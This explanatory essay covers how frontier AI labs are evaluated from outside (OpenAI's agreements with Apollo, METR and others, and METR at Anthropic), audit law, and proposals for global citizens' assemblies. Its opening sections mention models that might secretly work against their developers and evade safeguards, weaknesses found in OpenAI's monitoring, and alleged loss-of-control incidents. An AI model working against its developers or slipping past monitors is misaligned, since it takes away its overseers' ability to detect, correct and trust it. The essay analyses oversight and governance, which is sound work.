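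On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

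The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that it has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. The agreements provide "some of the same internal resources" that researchers use, depending on the evaluation. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI can restrict Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and nobody had announced a starting date. METR's placement at Anthropic is closer to what Amodei described in September.

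The terms vary a good deal, even for the same evaluator. The table includes a pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI around the time of the Hugging Face investigation. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the pilot's two researchers were escorted on site and had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards.

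| Evaluation | People and time | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | OpenAI could cut any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system | Two people, July 21 to August 11 | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the cuts |
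| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Anthropic can require narrow cuts, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI may cut confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also accepted a condition on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This condition prevents evaluators from publishing rumors as fact. It also gives OpenAI control over whether they can publish things that employees know but nobody wrote down, although its refusals may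 become public.

### Audits under the law

A voluntary arrangement can end when a company loses interest. In June, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wanted a government agency to be able to block dangerous models, as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft.

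Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a register of AI auditors. When audits are mandatory, a company can't respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next audit. A register can set minimum standards for auditors, but if a company can choose any auditor on it, the company can still look for the most lenient one.

Federal law could override such state rules. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. He adds that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. Thezvi relays his objections in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Congress passed a bill like this, the Illinois duty's survival to 2028 would depend on the bill's wording.

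The White House Accord of September 2026 commits the companies that signed it to independent assessments, but RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes that the accord gives no clear instructions for carrying them out. The rules that Australia announced in November would go further by making independent evaluation compulsory.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain company records. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, each side can ask the court to make the other hand over relevant documents. OpenAI would not choose who made those requests, though it could contest them.

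### Who chooses the examiner

The most common objection to these evaluations is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator can depend on a laboratory for access as well as money. METR refused payment for the Hugging Face investigation and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not depend on fees from any laboratory. But it can't study a company's unreleased models without the company's permission, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

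The companies also define much of what counts as dangerous. METR has reviewed several sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic measures itself against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it also writes. An honest evaluator could confirm that a company met its standard even if the standard was too low, and the company can also rewrite the standard. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control.

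Publishing the terms of an outside evaluation partly answers the objection. METR wants developers to disclose cuts and limits on access. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access and protection against retaliation by the companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Publishing the terms doesn't stop a company from choosing a friendly evaluator, but it helps readers judge how much the evaluator could have found.

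Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly team. But OpenAI gave its four outside organisations mostly different subjects. If Apollo overlooks a way for models to evade the safeguards, Goodfire may not be looking for it. To get a second opinion, OpenAI would have to give two teams the same question and let each answer before seeing the other's draft. This would cost more and expose the evidence to more people.

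Having the state appoint evaluators would directly address the problem of the company choosing its own. Anthropic compares METR's placement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank, unlike Anthropic, does not choose its examiner or negotiate what the regulator may conclude. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

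A state would have trouble hiring enough qualified evaluators, and a government that wanted its own companies to win an AI race might prefer lenient ones. The state could reduce these problems by assigning evaluators from existing organisations and publishing the reasons for its choices. Letting the state choose would still be better than letting the company choose, because legislators and courts can hold officials to account.

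### Reading a report without its evidence

Readers of METR's review of automated research at Anthropic, published on November 5, had to judge a serious conclusion without much of the evidence. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The review was separate from METR's new placement at the company.

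Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially valuable and might show competitors how to go faster. The risk of speeding up competitors is a serious reason to withhold the details, but Anthropic judges how large that risk is and also benefits commercially from keeping them secret.

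Critics can't find mistakes in evidence that Anthropic removed, but they can still compare the report's estimate with other measurements and argue about what should follow if it is roughly right. Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of this report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anyone can ask the company to explain publicly why it agrees or disagrees with her.

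A legislature can question the evaluators as well as the company. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September. Senators could ask an evaluator under oath, possibly in a closed session, whether a company's cuts hid anything important. Ordinary readers have only the evaluators' published statement about the cuts.

The published terms give critics and the public no say in choosing an evaluator or its questions. A company could change this without showing secrets to anyone else. It could publish the proposed questions, take suggestions for a week, and explain which ones it rejected. Critics could nominate one member of each team, who would accept the same confidentiality rules as the other members. Citizens could help decide how much risk is acceptable, perhaps through a body like the global assembly that Hélène Landemore and Audrey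 Tang propose.

Other people would probably have asked different questions about the July attack. Hugging Face, for example, might have wanted the investigators to find out whether OpenAI's new safeguards would prevent another attack, but the agreement excluded that question.

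## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI

Evaluators chosen by a laboratory may reassure its customers, but a competitor or a foreign government has less reason to believe them. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, think a global citizens' assembly could help. They had called for sortition, the random selection of citizens, in AI governance before the current alarm. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) points to a long tradition of public participation in policymaking, from Swiss and New England town meetings to East African barazas.

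### Two races and a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain why the AI race continues even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agree that it should slow down. American laboratories are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. The main American argument against binding rules is that China will win if American companies slow down. If the two countries stopped racing, the laboratories would lose their best excuse for continuing.

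Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days, if everyone stays at their post. A hunter who chases a passing hare gets a small but certain meal, and the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter chases the hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gains by racing on alone.

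The table uses invented payoffs for two laboratories. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B paces its work | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces its work** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by pacing its work if it is sure that B will pace too, because 4 is more than 3, but better by racing if it is sure that B will race, because 2 is more than 0. Let p be the probability that B paces. On average, A gets 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so pacing is better when p is more than two-thirds. The more rivals there are, the more each must trust the others. If a laboratory had five rivals, and just one of them racing would ruin the payoff from pacing, it would need to be about 92 percent sure that each would pace, since 0.92⁵ is about two-thirds.

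In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing brings a higher reward whatever the rival does. The table would become a prisoner's dilemma if the reward for racing alone rose from 3 to 5. A would then race even if it were certain that B was holding back, so assurance would not help. Landemore and Tang think this model, which an Axios headline had used to describe the laboratories' position, is the wrong one because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader.

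The laboratories' behaviour so far fits both games. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to rivals every week, so none wants to slow down first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company that was willing to slow down but feared its rivals would not might write such a rule, but so might one that wanted an excuse to race. A laboratory's behaviour once it was sure that its rivals had slowed down would show which game applies, but no laboratory has been in that position.

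The comparison is more doubtful for states. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes Donald Trump as strongly opposed to pacing the frontier and to any binding regulation of AI. If Trump values an American lead more than a shared slowdown, proof that China had slowed would not change his mind.

### What a witness could add

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs both verification and a witness all parties find credible. They think embedded evaluators could do the verification but could not be that witness, because the laboratories engage them and set the risk thresholds.

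A second calculation separates the two requirements. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be pacing or racing, and an evaluator always confirms pacing but exposes racing only with probability d. If the evaluator reports that B is pacing, A should believe this with probability 1/(2 − d). For that probability to reach the two-thirds A needs, d must be more than one half. d depends on how well the evaluator can detect cheating and on whether it would report what it found.

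| Chance that the evaluator detects cheating | Chance, in A's view, that it would then keep quiet | d | A's confidence after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 62.5%, too low |
| 80% | 25% | 60% | 71%, high enough |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 62.5%, too low |

A credible witness could move A from the first row to the second by making a cover-up less likely. But trust cannot make up for poor detection. In the last row, A trusts the evaluator completely but still has too little confidence to slow down.

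A slowdown in AI development is hard to detect at present. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Gladstone AI co-founder Jeremie Harris says the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown does not yet exist. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

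OpenAI has suggested one measure, perplexity, and Thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published this figure for its base models over time. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so it falls as models improve. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from ten equally likely options. OpenAI takes these measurements itself, so a rival would want someone else to repeat them.

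As witnesses, citizens would have the advantage of not depending on a laboratory for access, and Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be independent of national governments as well. But citizens cannot tell for themselves whether a training run has exceeded a limit, and if they only repeat what the companies' evaluators tell them, their testimony adds no new information. An assembly is better suited to judging conduct than to technical diagnosis, as the forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues. It could therefore decide what counts as keeping to the agreed pace, choose the evaluators and question them in front of their critics.

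Governments would also consider who the members were. A lottery that gave everyone on Earth an equal chance would fill 100 seats with about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. The US government might not trust what such an assembly said about a Chinese laboratory, especially if its Chinese members risked punishment at home for speaking freely. Members from other autocracies could face the same risk, and Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count of 91 autocracies and 88 democracies. Organisers could give the United States and China equal numbers of seats, which might make the assembly more credible to both governments as a witness but less representative of humanity.

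An assembly acting as a witness would also have to last, because each party needs to know that the others will keep cooperating. Most citizens' assemblies disband once they have reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more generally that research on AI and democracy concentrates on sortition and deliberation and neglects the enduring publics that shape how people act together. A permanent assembly with rotating members would partly answer this criticism, though each new group would need to learn the subject.

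### Landemore's plan in three stages

In the essay published a month earlier, Landemore focused on what people want AI to do and what it should never be allowed to do. She would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one, but fears there isn't time. So she proposes starting with something quick and improving it in later stages.

First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a short draft constitution within months. The draft could show where regions disagree. Landemore expects Western respondents to stress privacy and precaution, and African and Indian respondents to put more weight on development and on control of their own data.

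Next, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The participants could correct the reasons the models had given and replace some of the recommendations. She gives Meta's 2022 forum as an example of what this might look like.

Finally, local and national assemblies would meet in every country, if possible alongside referendums. A global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the earlier draft. If AI advanced too quickly for this, the world would at least have that draft.

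Landemore concedes that the people who use chatbots may not represent humanity. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, or roughly one person in eight, and many people use both. OpenAI, Meta and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, where about a sixth of humanity lives. Landemore also appeals to technology leaders in China, who could reach those people but could ask only questions that the Chinese government allowed.

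She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But in the United States, 133 years passed between the drafting of the constitution and the amendment that guaranteed women the vote, which makes it an awkward precedent for a plan meant to beat a deadline.

The models' own values are another problem. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. They also tended to narrow the range of moral views. Suppose 40 percent of the people in a region want a limit on AI for religious reasons and 60 percent want it to protect individual rights. A model with a secular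 bias might justify the limit only by rights. Most respondents could accept the rule, but the religious reason would be missing. Writing a separate draft for each region would not restore it if the same model wrote them all.

Landemore also worries about company control. If a single model writes the draft, all the reasons for it come from the laboratory that built the model. A dialogue among several models might leave a record of the positions considered and rejected, but a few companies would still control the models. This is a large part of why she wants people to take over in the later stages.

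The stag hunt essay adds to this difficulty, because if evaluators hired by the laboratories cannot reassure a rival government, a consultation on the laboratories' own chatbots probably can't either. The earlier company forums also showed that a host can keep a question off the agenda without influencing anyone's answer. Outsiders could write the questions for the first stage and publish them before the companies put them to users.

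### AI moderators and simulated citizens

In a deliberation, AI can keep time and invite quiet people to speak, as the software in Meta's forums did. It can also read what everyone has written, draft a statement that most might accept, collect objections and redraft. Drafting gives AI much more influence over the result, because it determines which objections lead to changes.

*韓國瑜：嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性* (United Daily News, 2026) reports on a forum where the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy had AI agents chair a citizens' discussion of mobile phones in schools. The agents were supposed to treat participants fairly and sort their points of agreement and disagreement as they spoke. One agent's voice was based on Tang's. A famous voice is a questionable choice for a test of equal treatment because it could give the chair extra authority.

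In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) accepts that practical limits have long held deliberation back, but concludes that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. For example, an official who receives a two-page summary of a million conversations needs some way to check it. One check that takes little work is to have people read a random sample of the conversations. If 5 percent of the conversations contain an objection that the summary leaves out, a sample of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). The readers would have to be independent of the company that supplied the model.

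Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, ask how AI tools could strengthen citizens' own capacity to deliberate. An assembly should look for this as well as quick agreement. By that standard, a tool that drafts a compromise could do harm even if everyone likes the text, because participants who leave the drafting to it get less practice at finding compromises themselves.

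Simulations have no human participants. A researcher gives a model a description, such as a 50-year-old farmer in Kenya, and asks it to answer as that person would, collecting thousands of answers in minutes. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this for replacing genuine participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens would say, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The Economist's findings that models compress moral diversity support their concern, since the simulated citizens would probably disagree too little.

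Simulated answers from an AI model might help organisers find confusing questions before putting them to real people. They can't show that anyone has accepted a risk, because a model simulating a Kenyan farmer would not be harmed if the experiment went wrong.

### Five designs from 2024

Landemore's plan combines several formats that others had already considered separately. In September 2024, Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, presented five options for global deliberation. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes the first as public input to scientific reports or global summits, through public delegates and regional panels held beforehand. Longterm Wiki lists all five in a summary of the underlying paper. The last column of the table covers how each option would handle a question about dangerous research.

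| Design | How it could work | Use for dangerous research |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels and public delegates comment on a scientific report or a summit | Delegates can question the report's authors, but may never learn what the authors left out |
| Independent global assembly | Citizens from many countries meet as one body | Members can question evaluators closely, but no government has to reply |
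| Distributed dialogues | Many groups hold their own discussions and organisers combine the results | People can discuss acceptable risks in their own language, but there are far too many of them to share a secret |
| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people contribute online | Organisers can collect views quickly, but participants may never answer one another |
| Commissioned topics | An existing deliberative body takes up AI | Staff and procedures are already in place, but AI has to compete with other subjects |

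The deliberative review is more modest than the stag hunt essay's assembly, but it would be easier to start because summits have set dates and scientific reports have named authors who can answer questions. If a report estimated the risk from AI systems that improve themselves, delegates could ask how confident its authors were and what evidence the laboratories had refused to give them. An independent assembly would first have to persuade such experts to attend.

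The first stage of Landemore's proposal is a collective intelligence process. The last stage begins with distributed dialogues in each country and ends with a global assembly. Because the assembly comes last, it would at least start with a record of what many other people had said.

### The Citizens' Track in Geneva

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give ordinary people a regular part in such meetings. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat.

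The campaign seeks to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It also wants a community's decisions about AI to be informed by everyone they affect. It launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, and on July 11 it told subscribers about events in the city and a new Partnership Hub on Participatory AI.

On July 31 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, describing them as practical steps to support a citizens' track. The UN had probably not agreed to these steps in Geneva, since the campaign was still asking for them. The campaign evidently gained attention and some partners there, but there is no sign that the UN gave citizens a formal role or promised to answer their recommendations.

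The campaign has since turned to preparing local discussions. It planned September workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, Ugandan Women in AI and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India. None of them is a frontier AI laboratory or a national government, so the campaign still has to persuade the companies that hold the evidence and the governments that would have to act on the results.

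Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that such an assembly could educate and activate millions of people and counter the arms race between nations. They wrote in March 2025 that organisers were setting up the Global Citizens' Assembly, which would focus first on climate and that year's UN climate summit. The assembly would therefore have to take up AI later or alongside climate.

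### Speed, cost and languages

The fastest part of Landemore's plan would take months, and the whole process would take several years. If recursive self-improvement begins in earnest by the spring of 2027, as most people Eli Pariser spoke to at The Curve expected, only her first stage could finish in time. That stage would show what people want, but laboratories could not use it to check whether others were keeping to a limit.

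Money would probably be a smaller obstacle. If each of the UN's 193 member states held an assembly like the Swiss one, with 40 people for four days, there would be 7,720 participants. At a hypothetical A$750 per person per day, these national assemblies would cost about A$23 million in total, not counting the global assembly. That is roughly what OpenAI says it spends in a month on reviewing its past incidents.

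Recruitment would be harder to scale up. The Swiss organisers needed 7,000 addresses to find their 40 participants. Doing the same in all 193 countries would take about 1.35 million addresses, and some governments have no reliable register to draw them from. The organisers of a 2021 global assembly on climate dealt with this by choosing places at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations then found people living nearby and helped them take part.

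The source of the money matters as well as the amount. Landemore wants technology leaders to commit substantial resources to her plan, and they can easily afford it. But if OpenAI paid for an assembly that would report on OpenAI, its competitors would doubt the report for the same reason they doubt OpenAI's evaluators. Several rivals could instead each pay a fixed sum into a fund, covering several years in advance, so that none could cut off the money after an unwelcome finding.

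Language differences complicate the discussion. A meeting in 20 languages requires translation in 380 directions, from each language into the 19 others. If interpreters always go through English, there are only 38, but a Brazilian then hears a remark made in Hindi after two translations, and a mistake in the first carries over into the second. AI can do much of this work. Anthropic's 2025 interviews with Claude users covered 70 languages in a week. Because the assembly is supposed to check on AI companies, though, human interpreters should at least review the important passages.

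Some translation mistakes would be hard to notice. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American who proposes a limit for the sake of safety may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, while a Chinese listener may think of national security. The assembly could approve a sentence that its members understood differently, and the two governments would discover this only when they tried to apply it.

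### Governments that have promised nothing

Landemore does not expect courts to enforce her global constitution. She compares it to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaign groups cite. Many signatories violate that declaration, but it has become more influential over decades. A declaration can help against torture even if it works slowly, because each year of better conduct does some good. It is less useful against a race in which one country's defection may spoil the result for everyone.

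She also suggests that states that refuse to take part could lose some diplomatic credibility, as well as access to joint safety research and to preferential arrangements for chips or computing power. Such penalties could help even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth 5 and a shared slowdown 4, any penalty for racing greater than 1 makes the slowdown more attractive, provided that the rival also slows down. But an assembly does not control the supply of chips, so other governments and companies would have to impose the penalty, which is difficult when the target is the United States or China.

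Public opinion may be the assembly's best source of influence in democracies. Wiblin reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, while introducing an interview with Tang, that such polls can only broadly indicate how people might judge a specific proposal. An assembly could tell politicians which limits people would support after hearing the drawbacks. Rulers who do not face free elections have less reason to care what the public would support.

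Landemore names the UN as the natural convener of the final assembly. But national governments make up the UN and fund it, which is hard to reconcile with her and Tang's wish for a body independent of them. The UN could provide official standing and meeting rooms while a separate organisation ran the lottery and chose the witnesses. The Chinese and US governments could still pressure the UN, but they would find it harder to change the evidence the assembly hears.

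A national body could have more power than a global one, though over a smaller area. In Frazier's proposal, the council of 100 Americans would select three constitutions from a pool that included drafts by the laboratories, and the federal government's purchasing power would give companies a reason to care about the choice. The council would have no power over a Chinese laboratory, so it could do little about the race between countries.

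### What the members would see

Landemore's August plan doesn't mention access to information inside the laboratories. People can use published material to answer a question such as what AI should never be allowed to do, but access would matter a great deal if the same assembly had to confirm that a company was keeping to a limit. The stag hunt essay leaves it to evaluators to look inside the systems. The stated goals of the Citizens' Track don't mention company records. Longterm Wiki's list of practical problems from the options paper includes recruitment, agenda-setting and combining results, but not secret evidence.

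In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang calls for every check to be "thoroughly open and transparent", so that people can verify what AI is doing. She compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. She wants uses known to be safe, such as translation, to keep accelerating, and to receive the computing power meant for poorly understood systems. An assembly could publicly discuss where to draw the line between safe uses and poorly understood systems.

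The assembly could not safely publish information hazards or trade secrets, or let all its members read them in private. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak among 100 members is about 63 percent. The risk is probably higher for a global assembly, because a foreign intelligence service could threaten a member's family.

The assembly could instead publish the limit, the method of checking and the result, while a small inspection team kept the underlying records. The team might report only that a laboratory had stayed below an agreed amount of computing power. The United States and China could each nominate some of the inspectors, and any inspector could publish a dissent, so that both countries could trust the result. Laboratories would have to let in inspectors chosen by a rival state, which is much more access than Anthropic and OpenAI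 have offered their evaluators.

Democracy Without Borders describes an older proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly selected from all over the world, or to add such an assembly to the board. Directors of a Delaware corporation such as OpenAI have a legal right to inspect its records for purposes related to their role. If the citizens became full directors, they could demand files that an outside assembly could only request. They would also owe the company loyalty and confidentiality, which would give a rival laboratory good reason to question their independence from OpenAI.
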